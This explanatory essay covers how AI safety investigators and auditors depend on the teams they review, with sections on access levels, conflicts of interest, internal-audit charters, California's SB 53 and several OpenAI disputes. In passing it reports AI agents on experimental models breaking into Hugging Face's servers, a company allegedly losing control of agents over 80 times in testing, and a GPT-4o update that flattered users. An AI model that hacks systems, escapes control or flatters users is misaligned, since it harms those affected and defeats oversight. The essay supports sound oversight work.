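# When Safety Investigators Depend on the Investigated Team for Access

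## What safety investigators need from the teams they review

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use employees, auditors and outside researchers to check whether their systems are safe. These investigators test models for dangerous abilities, examine the safeguards around them and compare a company's conduct with its published safety commitments. Almost all of them need the reviewed team, meaning the team, company or agency whose work they are checking, to provide a copy of the system, a login, an explanation of how the system works and somebody to answer questions. The reviewed team can therefore influence the findings without editing the report. Internal auditors, government inspectors and security testers have faced the same difficulty for decades.

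### A review of an unreleased model

Suppose a company plans to release a new language model in three weeks, and an investigator on its safety team has to find out whether the model could help an attacker break into computer networks. The investigator's requests in this example are routine.

The investigator begins by asking the training team for a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from one moment in its training. The team can refuse because training is unfinished, delay until a final version exists, perhaps four days before the release, or hand over a version that already declines dangerous questions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such safeguards can hide the upper limit of a model's abilities, so evaluators sometimes work with a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse.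 The team may also keep training the model after handing over the checkpoint. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose checks that include a cryptographic comparison between the version evaluators tested and the version the company put into service.

The investigator then needs an account on the servers that run the model. Security staff usually grant it, so a refusal can come from people who have no stake in the result and may have good reasons. Log-probabilities, which score how likely the model is to produce each possible next word, make measurements more precise. But Charnock and colleagues note that someone who has them can also work out details of the model's size and architecture. Security staff might therefore allow only typed questions and written answers, or cap the number of questions per hour. A low cap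 can leave the investigator with too few answers for a statistically meaningful result.

Once the account works, the investigator finds that the model scores oddly low on one family of hacking tasks. Either the model lacks the skill, or something in the training pipeline (the data filtering, training and fine-tuning that produce the model) has suppressed it. Only the engineers who built the pipeline are likely to know which. They are usually willing to explain, but they are busy with the release and offer half an hour the following Thursday. They answer the questions they are asked, but an investigator won't ask about a filtering step they have never heard of.

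Investigators also need logs of how staff have used the model inside the company. The people who run the logging system can withhold entries that contain personal data or trade secrets, or supply an extract instead of the full logs. Delay matters more here than elsewhere because companies delete logs on a schedule. Gomez and colleagues give a made-up but plausible example of an audit finding that a company had deleted the key data on an incident, under its standard retention rule, before anyone investigated.

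Managers decide who is free to be interviewed, and company lawyers may want to limit what the investigator hears. Each interviewee then decides how much to say. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) lists several reasons employees hold back. They may fear retaliation from colleagues or managers, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. Their pay may also depend on the launch going well.

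The training team comments on the draft report, and many of its comments are useful because engineers catch errors of fact. They may also dispute the word "serious", ask the investigator to remove a confidential detail that a conclusion depends on, or request another round of tests that cannot finish before the release date. The head of the safety team, who signs the report, decides which of these changes to accept.

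Executives decide whether to release, and they can go ahead before the report is final unless the company's own rules prevent it. Homewood and colleagues describe three policies a company could follow if its reviewer finds that it has broken its safety framework, which is its published plan for managing severe risks. The company can delay nothing, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. Even the most demanding package of measures they suggest includes only the second policy.

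Each refusal in this review has a respectable reason, so everyone involved could be acting in good faith. An investigator often can't tell an obstructive team from a busy one, because both send the same replies.

### Four meanings of "access"

A company that says it gave an investigator "access" may mean any of four things. The most familiar is credentials, the permissions to use a system. Charnock and colleagues grade these for AI models. With black-box access, an evaluator can ask the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities. White-box access is full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further).

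Besides access, investigators need to know where the system's training data came from, the results of the company's own tests and the design of the system's safeguards. Without this knowledge, an investigator with white-box access can run any experiment but may not know which ones are worth running.

In many companies, the reviewed team's staff time is the scarcest of the four. Charnock and colleagues treat it mainly as a burden on the company, because somebody has to set up the secure accounts and oversee the evaluation, and the people with the right experience may have no hours to spare. Investigators also need staff time to gather evidence, because some facts about a training run are known only to the engineers who carried it out.

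The last meaning is control over when tests begin, how long they last and how much computing power they may use. According to Charnock and colleagues, some outside evaluators get no access before release, some get less than a week and some get more than 20 business days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK government's AI Security Institute both had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, find bugs in those tests and run them again. Giving them that time takes up company staff hours and may delay the launch.

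Any of these four needs can go unmet while the others are met, and different people control them. Standing access, which an investigator does not have to request for each review, removes the wait for credentials and gives the investigator some documents. It does not make engineers more available or change the release date.

### Four kinds of information

Homewood and colleagues divide audit evidence into structural, procedural, operational and technical information, roughly in order of how close it brings the reviewer to what actually happens. Gomez and colleagues used this scheme to ask what an auditor could still conclude if each kind were missing.

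| Kind of information | What it covers | Example from a model review | What an investigator cannot conclude without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | How the company intends to govern safety: organisation charts, board minutes, policies | The policy on who may approve a release | Who is accountable for the decision, and whether the board oversees it |
| Procedural | How the company turns those intentions into steps: written procedures, system documentation, test methods | The written method for testing hacking ability | Whether the tests and safeguards have a sound design |
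| Operational | What staff do in practice: interviews, incident records, internal messages, walkthroughs of a process | An engineer's account of a test that the team skipped | Whether staff follow the written procedures |
| Technical | The model and its infrastructure: weights, evaluation results, code, system logs | The checkpoint and the investigator's own test results | Whether the model has the dangerous ability, and whether the safeguards stop it |

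The categories overlap. Homewood and colleagues mention logs as procedural information in one place and list system logs as technical in another. The broad order is still useful because it separates good paperwork from good practice. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident-handling policies before its 2017 data breach. It had also left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers used them. A reviewer who read only the documents could have given Equifax a favourable report.

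An investigator with partial information can still reach a limited conclusion. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could fine-tune its gpt-oss-120b model to a dangerous level of ability. METR worked from a description of the method, without the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and without running its own tests. Gomez and colleagues observe that this was enough for a bounded opinion on whether the method was adequate. METR could not have measured the model independently from the description alone.

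Auditors distinguish "reasonable assurance", which requires a minimum amount of evidence, from "limited assurance", which is all they may offer when they have less evidence. Gomez and colleagues say that internal auditors who cannot obtain technical information should state how the gap affects their conclusions. A restriction on what an investigator may examine is a scope limitation, and a reader who does not know about it will think the findings establish more than they do.

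For AI companies, information that is more useful to an investigator is usually also more sensitive. Much structural information is already public or close to it. Internal messages and incident records can embarrass a company or expose a weak control. Anyone who stole the weights would have the model itself. A company therefore has the strongest reasons to keep secret the material that an investigator needs to check the model directly. Some arrangements fall between refusal and full disclosure. For example, OpenAI let Apollo Research read the internal reasoning traces of its o3 and o4-mini models, for a fixed period and at a capped rate, to look for signs of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend.

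### Who the investigators are

An internal safety team consists of company employees who test models, design safeguards or both, and it reports to the company's management. Internal audit is the function that checks an organisation's own risk management and controls. The auditors are usually employees, though the organisation may hire an outside firm for some or all of the work, and their head, the chief audit executive, reports to the board under a written charter. An inspector general is an official inside a US government agency who has a legal duty to audit and investigate it, and who reports to both the agency's head and Congress. A red team is authorised to attack an organisation's systems to find their weaknesses. Its members may be staff or contractors, and they report to whoever in the organisation commissioned the exercise. An outside assessor works for another body, such as METR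 or Apollo Research, and reports to that body and to the company on terms the two have agreed. Some outside assessors work from inside the company.

The usual framework for these roles within a company is the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. In this model, the first line is the managers and staff who deliver the organisation's products and manage the associated risks. The second line, which includes compliance and information security staff, contributes expertise, monitors the first line and challenges it. Internal audit is the third line and answers to the board. External auditors and regulators are outside all three. The IIA replaced its earlier paper on the model on 8 July 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*), but the new version keeps the core structure (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on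 the Three Lines Model*).

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) starts his case for a separate third line with part-time directors who are responsible for overseeing risk but rely on executives for their information. The chief risk officer tells them how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells them how far they can trust that report.

In an AI company, the first line includes the training team, safety teams when they build safeguards into the product, and developers who run evaluations on their own model during training. A team that tests models other people built, and can object to their release, has a second-line role. Schuett notes that some developers have a separate team run further evaluations before deployment, with prompts that the development team has not seen. Many safety teams do both kinds of work, which the IIA allows.

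The investigator in the imaginary review is therefore in the second line, but the IIA's principles promise "unfettered access to people, resources, and data" only to internal audit. The IIA accepts that the head of a second-line team may report directly to the board, and in some regulated financial firms the law requires this. Even so, it describes second-line roles as "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities". A direct line to the board can help a safety team a great deal, but on this view the team is still part of the management whose decisions it is checking.

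Few AI companies seem to have had a third line of defense. Using public information available in 2024, Schuett found no sign that the leading developers had set up an internal audit function, but noted that they might have one under another name. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues still saw little evidence of independent checks on company-wide governance and controls, as opposed to tests of particular models.

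The lines also overlap in industries that have had them for much longer. In a North American survey that the IIA (2026) cites, 34% of chief audit executives said that in 2025 they also ran their organisation's risk management programme, which is second-line work. Internal auditors also have to work with the people they audit. *Tone at the Top* (2026), the IIA's newsletter for directors, says that independence "does not mean complete isolation", and an auditor with full access to the company's systems still needs the engineers to explain what the records mean.

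## Conflicts of interest inside AI companies

An investigator inside an AI company has the same employer as the people under review and will usually need their help again within weeks. Both sides can therefore have reasons to prefer a milder finding that are unrelated to its accuracy. This is a conflict of interest even if nobody acts on it. Some of these conflicts affect what the reviewed team shows the investigator, and others affect what the investigator is willing to see or write down.

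### How a reviewed team can limit a review

Once a company has fixed a launch date, delay hurts the investigator much more than the team under review. Suppose the launch is 15 working days away and the evaluation needs ten. A team that takes five days to hand over the model has used up all the spare time without refusing anything. If it takes eight, the investigator must drop three days of tests or ask executives to postpone the launch, which makes the investigator look like the cause of the delay. An outright refusal is easier to handle, because the investigator can record it and take it to a senior manager. There is little record of slow replies unless the investigator logs when they asked and when the answer came.

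The reviewed team can also influence the scope of the review, usually before testing begins. It knows the system best, so it often drafts the scope or comments on it. It may offer the parts it has finished and documented, and suggest leaving an experimental version for a later review. The resulting report can miss the main danger even if every finding in it is accurate.

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that the company deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with its models. If so, a review limited to released products would have examined the safeguards but missed the models that carried out the attack,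 and investigators who didn't notice this gap could not have reported it.

The reviewed team also interprets its own records for the investigator. An engineer might explain that a gap in the logs comes from a known fault in the logging system. The investigator can accept this or spend two days checking it, and with a launch approaching they will often accept it. The explanation then appears in the report as a fact. Investigators can reduce the problem by asking two people the same question separately, reproducing a sample of results, and marking which statements they checked and which the team supplied. These steps take time, and the team may also control how much time the investigator has.

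### Why an investigator may hold back

Investigators who need the investigated team's goodwill to get access have a reason to soften their reports. They might change "serious" to "moderate", move a finding to an appendix, or mention it to the team in conversation and leave it out of the report. Some of this is reasonable, since raising a fault informally can get it fixed sooner than a formal finding would. But the board never learns about faults left out of the report, and investigators may find it hard to tell whether they are being tactful or giving in to pressure.

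Self-review, in which people check work they designed, built or approved, creates a conflict of interest even when nobody pressures them. People who built a safeguard tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they built it, and any flaw they find is their own. AI companies can't easily avoid self-review, because few people understand a new safeguard well and most of them helped build it.

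A further conflict arises when the investigator and the reviewed team report to the same executive, who may have a launch to deliver while also setting the investigator's budget, pay and priorities. Executives can also dissolve a team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company broke up a team it had created in 2024 to promote its stated mission, and transferred the seven members elsewhere. Promoting a mission is different from evaluating models, and companies reorganise for many ordinary reasons, but management can dissolve a safety team that reports to it in the same way.

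Many employees of AI companies also own shares or options. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June. An investigator who delays a flagship model just before a listing may reduce their own wealth and their colleagues'. But a shareholder who plans to hold for ten years also has reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company, so the conflict is strongest for people who expect to sell soon.

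Investigators may also fear retaliation, such as dismissal, a poor performance review or exclusion from meetings. When an employer dismisses someone after a dispute and keeps the details private, even a justified dismissal can frighten the remaining staff as much as retaliation would. In February 2026 KFGO, a US radio station, summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive after she opposed a planned release of AI erotica. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male coworker, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Her former colleagues had no obvious way to find out who was right.

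### An invented example with numbers

The figures in this example are invented and do not describe any real company. They illustrate how an investigator who cares about safety can sensibly choose to hold back.

Suppose an investigator has found a fault, and reporting it in full is worth 10 points to them. They expect to review the same team eight more times, and they believe a full report carries a 30% chance of worse access in each of those reviews. Each review with worse access would lose them 5 points, because they would find less. The expected loss is 0.30 × 8 × 5 = 12 points, which is more than the 10 they gain from reporting in full. If they soften the finding until nobody reacts to it, they gain and lose nothing, so they are better off softening it.

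If the investigator has standing access, and this cuts the chance of worse access to 5%, the expected loss falls to 0.05 × 8 × 5 = 2, and reporting in full leaves the investigator 8 better off. With the other figures unchanged, reporting in full benefits the investigator as long as the chance of worse access is below 25%.

The number of future reviews matters as much as the chance of losing access. If that chance is 30%, the investigator's expected loss from reporting the fault is 9 with six further reviews and 10.5 with seven, which is enough to make them soften the finding instead of reporting it. This gives a company some reason to rotate its investigators. An outside assessor who hopes for repeat work has the same conflict of interest as an employee.

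Real investigators can also soften a finding by degrees. A milder version might, for example, keep 6 of the 10 points of value and provoke the reviewed team less.

| Choice (all figures invented) | Value to the investigator | Chance of worse access in each review | Expected cost over 8 reviews | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full report, access on request | 10 | 30% | 12 | −2 |
| Milder report, access on request | 6 | 10% | 4 | 2 |
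| Full report, standing access | 10 | 5% | 2 | 8 |
| Milder report, standing access | 6 | 2% | 0.8 | 5.2 |

When investigators must request access from the team they are investigating, a milder report serves them better than either a full report or silence. This is probably closer to how softening happens in practice, since few investigators would hide a serious fault but many might agree to describe it more mildly.

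The model's 10 is the value of the finding to the investigator, but the finding could be worth far more to the people whom the fault might harm. The model also leaves out the risk of being found out. If a softened finding had a 20% chance of coming to light after an accident, with a loss of 15 to the investigator's reputation, the expected loss of 3 would make silence worse than a full report. Also missing from the model are the teams that respond to a fair but critical report by cooperating more, and the many investigators who would report a fault because it is their job, without making any such calculation.

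The drop from 30% to 5% also overstates the benefit of standing access, which gives investigators a login but not an engineer's time. Arithmetic can't show how much dependence changes real findings; that requires evidence from people who do this work.

### Three earlier cases at OpenAI

Most of the public record concerns OpenAI, partly because so many of its staff have spoken to reporters or published their reasons for leaving. This doesn't show that other companies manage these conflicts better. Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" when he resigned in February 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He did not say exactly why he was leaving, and his statement is too general to link to any particular conflict.

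In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work over four years. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that company leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who led the team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that month that the team had at times struggled for computing power. He also said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in *Fortune*, August 2024).

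This case illustrates the conflict of interest created by shared managers, because the executives who divided up the company's computers were also responsible for its products. The promise was difficult to enforce because it set a total over four years without specifying how much the team should receive in the first year. The case provides little evidence about softened findings, since the Superalignment team did long-term research and did not review other teams' launches.

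In July 2024, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, the *Washington Post* reported that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. According to the paper's sources, the company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were complete. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the paper that they took place within a single week, which was enough time to finish them, but that the schedule had been squeezed and the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

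Both accounts describe the testing as hurried, but they differ on whether the hurry made the testing worse. The case is good evidence that a launch date can put a review under time pressure even when the testers have access to the model. It does not show that anyone refused them access, or that the tests missed a dangerous ability that a longer schedule would have revealed.

The best documented of these cases is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In an account published on 2 May, the company said that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that automated evaluations and trials with a small group of users had looked good. None of the evaluations it used to decide on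 launches measured sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to give more weight to testers' judgement and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch.

The testers in this case had access, used it and said what they thought. Those who decided on the launch gave more weight to measurements than to the testers' impression, which nobody could quantify. Standing access would have made no difference. An investigator can be frank and well informed and still have no influence on the decision, particularly if the company has never decided what kind of doubt is serious enough to delay a release.

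### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in autumn 2026, and the *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the newspaper reported that the company suspected them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

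OpenAI asked METR to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact inside OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, reported security concerns that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model would make the model harder to monitor. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised to give independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access, roughly what the company's own risk staff have. The dismissals followed within about three weeks.

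OpenAI said on 1 October that the three dismissed safety researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depends on. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company describes a pattern of misconduct that included a number of violations, but does not give the specific reasons. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

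The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a longer account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of 8 October to the company's safety oversight bodies. They said they had not knowingly dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also denied being the source for *The Information*, and said the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree to limits on models that nobody can monitor. They had heard rumours that they had shared a memo written for the board, but said OpenAI had never raised this with them.

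Only Korbak's account is directly about an outside investigator. He said OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter describes the investigation as unprecedented, with internal policies "being developed in real time", and says he tried to follow the rules in place at the time.

Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so that people can still catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. The letter says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

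Wang had received access to an executive's email account for recruiting and, according to the letter, asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. The department did not remove it. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

The two sides' accounts may be partly compatible, since Korbak could have been doing his assigned job and still have sent METR something he should not have. They disagree mainly about the rules, which OpenAI calls clear and the researchers describe as unfinished. The written policies in force in August, Korbak's messages to METR and any approvals from his managers would help settle this, but OpenAI had published none of them by 9 October. OpenAI had written the rules, investigated the alleged breaches and decided on the penalty, in a case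 that included contact with METR, which was investigating the company.

The case shows how a company can remove the people an outside investigator relies on for explanations, and how fear can spread without proof of retaliation. Korbak and colleagues wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and that if conduct that was normal last month now justifies dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They have a stake in the dispute, and a few quotations can't show how widespread the fear was. OpenAI had previously dismissed safety researchers over suspected leaks, including Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Two similar episodes would make staff more cautious even if the company had been right both times.

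The public evidence does not establish that OpenAI meant to punish safety work. The dismissals also cannot have changed METR's findings on the Hugging Face attack, because METR had published them about a month earlier. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR. That did not happen, and in November OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations whose staff would assess it from inside. The letter's most practical request was for written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would protect both the company's secrets and its staff.

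### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, two days after the dismissals became public. He had been at the company for three and a half years. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that the press had reported no connection between his departure and the dismissals.

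Robinson argued that OpenAI had succeeded by releasing products, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as AI systems become more capable. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but said they could not take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". He said AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, where backup systems and slow planning keep a single human error from causing a disaster.

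*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) includes a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson. The spokesperson said the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring of its models, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. This leaves Robinson's main complaint, about the pace of launches, largely unanswered. However, Constantin adds that in the same week OpenAI had shelved the launch of an Astra model that failed the company's own safety tests, which counts in its favour.

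Robinson's account supports the view that launch pressure gradually weakens safety work even when nobody obstructs it. He was well placed to judge because he was responsible for the safety reports on 12 launches. But he describes a culture, and his complaint about pace isn't evidence that a manager altered any of those reports or that a team withheld information from him.

Robinson's career also illustrates self-review. *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026), the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk's version of an AFP report, says that he also led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The company's launch reports describe how each new model measures up to this safety framework. Someone who wrote a standard knows it well but may be slow to notice what it omits. Nothing suggests that this happened to Robinson, whose public criticism of the company went well beyond its written rules.

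### What California's SB 53 protects

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has given safety staff at the largest AI developers specific whistleblower protection since 1 January 2026. The act applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to capture only the most advanced models. Its whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that includes most of the investigators at these companies.

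A developer may not punish such an employee for certain disclosures, or use a policy or contract to prevent them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

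This second ground may be more useful to an investigator. The act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. An investigator who finds that the company skipped a test promised in its framework could therefore report a breach of the law without having to show that a catastrophe was likely.

Large developers must also provide a way for these employees to report concerns anonymously inside the company. Developers must update the person who reported a concern every month and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter, except those whom the report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This demanding standard helps employees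 who can't see the company's private reasoning. Courts can also order a developer to stop retaliating and award legal fees to an employee who wins.

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect disclosures only to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They do not cover disclosures to an outside evaluator such as METR. If Korbak's account of his dismissal is right, the rules would probably not have protected his conversations with METR in themselves, even if they concerned safety. He would have had a stronger claim if he had also reported a qualifying danger to a manager or the attorney general and could show that the report contributed to his dismissal. No such report appears in the researchers' letter. Other employment laws might help, but they do not give staff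 a general right to share confidential material with outside researchers.

The California Attorney General may have particular reason to welcome disclosures from staff. In the November 2026 lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, the state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If these allegations are accurate, even a state investigator with legal powers can still depend on the company's own account, and an employee who knows what happened could provide the missing information.

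SB 53 does much less about the everyday conflicts. Its whistleblower rules give an investigator no right to a login, a checkpoint or an hour of an engineer's time. An employee who believes a team has answered more slowly since the last critical report would struggle to prove retaliation, and the delay might have an innocent explanation. The rules protect the developer's own employees, so the staff of outside evaluators must rely mainly on their contracts with the company.

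## The case for access guaranteed by the board: internal audit

SB 53 leaves investigators dependent on the reviewed team for access. In internal auditing, a profession Gomez and colleagues date to the 1930s, the company's board has long decided in advance what auditors may examine. The board has authority over both the auditors and the team under review, so the auditors don't need the team's permission.

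Much of the argument for a board guarantee is about timing. A board that settles access in January does not know which team will have something awkward to explain in June, so it can weigh secrecy against scrutiny without taking sides. By June, the team will have a respectable reason for every refusal, such as an unfinished model or a design that rivals would like to steal. Without a guarantee, an investigator has to argue about that reason with the team itself. A guarantee still lets the team object, and the team may be right, but someone else decides whether the objection is good enough.

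Directors also need the information themselves. When Schuett wrote, OpenAI's safety framework allowed its board to overrule executives, and Anthropic's required the board to approve any changes to it. Directors who learn about a model only from the executives who want to release it are poorly placed to use such powers.

The guarantee covers access to people as well as files, and it comes with some protection for the auditor's budget and job.

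The evidence that internal audit works is encouraging but indirect. Schuett cites studies that link it to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to pay for good auditors. He found no research on the benefits of internal audit at advanced AI developers.

### The charter and the powers behind it

Under the profession's rules, the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the board gives the audit function a mandate that sets out its authority, role and responsibilities. The board also approves a charter that records the mandate, the scope of the work, the reporting lines and the support the board expects from management. The board and senior managers are supposed to ensure that auditors have unrestricted access to the "data, records, information, personnel, and physical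 properties" that the mandate requires.

How auditors get that access in practice is only a suggested topic for the charter, so a company could adopt one that guarantees full access without specifying who issues the logins. At an AI company, a useful charter would list what auditors are likely to need, such as model checkpoints, raw evaluation logs and internal messages, and set a deadline for staff to answer requests.

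The chief audit executive reports to the board on the substance of the work. The board authorises the executive's appointment and removal, approves the audit plan and budget, and should meet them at least once a year without other executives present. But it only gives senior management its views on their pay. The Institute of Internal Auditors also considers it good practice for the chief audit executive to report to the chief executive on administrative matters, because this gives them the standing to challenge other managers. A chief executive who dislikes an audit therefore can't dismiss the chief audit executive without the board's authorisation, but may still influence their bonus.

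Slow replies are hard to complain about in an ordinary safety review, but under the Standards, managers' failure to provide information "in a timely manner" counts as interference. An auditor can report a pattern of delay to the board without proving that anyone intended it. The Institute of Internal Auditors also warns against basing auditors' pay mainly on feedback from the managers they audit.

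Under the Standards, auditors may not assess activities for which they were previously responsible, and their objectivity is presumed to be impaired if they held that responsibility within the past 12 months. An engineer who helped build a safeguard in March and then joined the audit team normally could not audit it until the following March. If the chief audit executive is also responsible for another function, such as risk management, somebody independent of the audit team must oversee audits of that function.

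All of this depends on the board's willingness to take part. The Standards apply to auditors, not directors, and the Institute of Internal Auditors cannot make a board hand over a file. If a board refuses one of the conditions, the chief audit executive must explain how the refusal could harm the work and discuss alternatives. If they still disagree, the chief audit executive can conclude that the function does not meet the Standards and should document why.

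### What happens to a refused request

Suppose an auditor is checking whether an AI company followed its safety framework before a release. The auditor asks the evaluation team for the complete logs of its hacking tests, including any discarded runs. The team's manager refuses because the logs would reveal the design of an unreleased model, and offers a summary instead. The steps that follow come from the Standards.

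The auditor must decide whether the summary is good enough. The Institute of Internal Auditors treats evidence as more reliable when auditors obtain it directly or from an independent source. The auditor cannot tell from the evaluation team's summary whether the team had good reasons to discard those runs, so the refusal is a scope limitation. The auditor must discuss it with management and try to resolve it. The manager might, for example, let the auditor read the logs on a company computer without copying them.

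If the manager still refuses on Friday, the chief audit executive would usually raise the dispute with senior executives, partly so that the board hears the executives' side accurately. If that fails, the chief audit executive must take it to the board. The directors can tell the team to provide the logs or decide that secrecy matters more. The Standards don't oblige them to support the auditor. But they will have made the decision themselves, whereas in an ordinary review they might never learn that the discarded runs existed.

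If the auditor never sees the logs, the auditor must explain the limitation in the final report and consider whether the missing evidence is itself a finding. The chief audit executive must also confirm the audit function's independence to the board every year and report any incidents that may have impaired it, so the refusal may come up again months after the launch. A manager who expects all this has a good reason to hand over the logs on Wednesday. Much of the guarantee's value is probably in keeping disputes from reaching the board at all.

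This procedure can be too slow. Boards typically meet formally once a quarter, and the launch may be three weeks away. Under the Standards, each company writes its own procedure for escalating disputes, so an AI company could require a named director to rule within two working days. Without a deadline like this, the team could lose the dispute and still release the model before the auditor reads any logs.

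Even with a prompt ruling, auditors cannot stop a release. Managers decide how to act on the findings. If they miss their own deadlines, the chief audit executive has to judge whether they have accepted more risk than the company is supposed to tolerate.

### What auditors would do at an AI company

Schuett suggests that internal auditors at an AI developer could examine how the company chooses which dangerous abilities to test for, and could commission an outside red team to look for security weaknesses. They could also attend the meetings where staff discuss worrying test results, and challenge interpretations that favor the launch.

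He also wants them to check whether the company follows its safety framework. Some frameworks commit a developer to pause its work if its safeguards are too weak for the model's abilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, and may come to treat the framework as a formality. Internal audit seems best suited to this check. Auditors have long experience comparing conduct with written rules, and they can do it without being better at testing models than the people who built them.

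Gomez and colleagues divide the possible scope into three levels. A model-level audit checks whether the tests for dangerous abilities reflect the model's real behaviour and whether its safeguards work. It provides the most direct evidence of danger, but its results go out of date fastest, it needs the rarest skills, and it is the most likely to delay a release.

A system-level audit examines the controls around the model, including access permissions, monitoring, incident response and protection of the weights. It can show whether the company would notice a successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), but not how often jailbreaks succeed. A governance-level audit examines who may approve a release and whether the board receives the right information. It is the cheapest kind and its findings stay valid longest, but, as the Equifax breach showed, a company can have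 sound procedures and still run unpatched software.

A board's guarantee of access is likely to help most with governance and system audits. Much of their evidence consists of minutes, approvals and access records, which other departments often hold. In a model-level audit, however, the auditor may have all the files and still need the training team to explain them.

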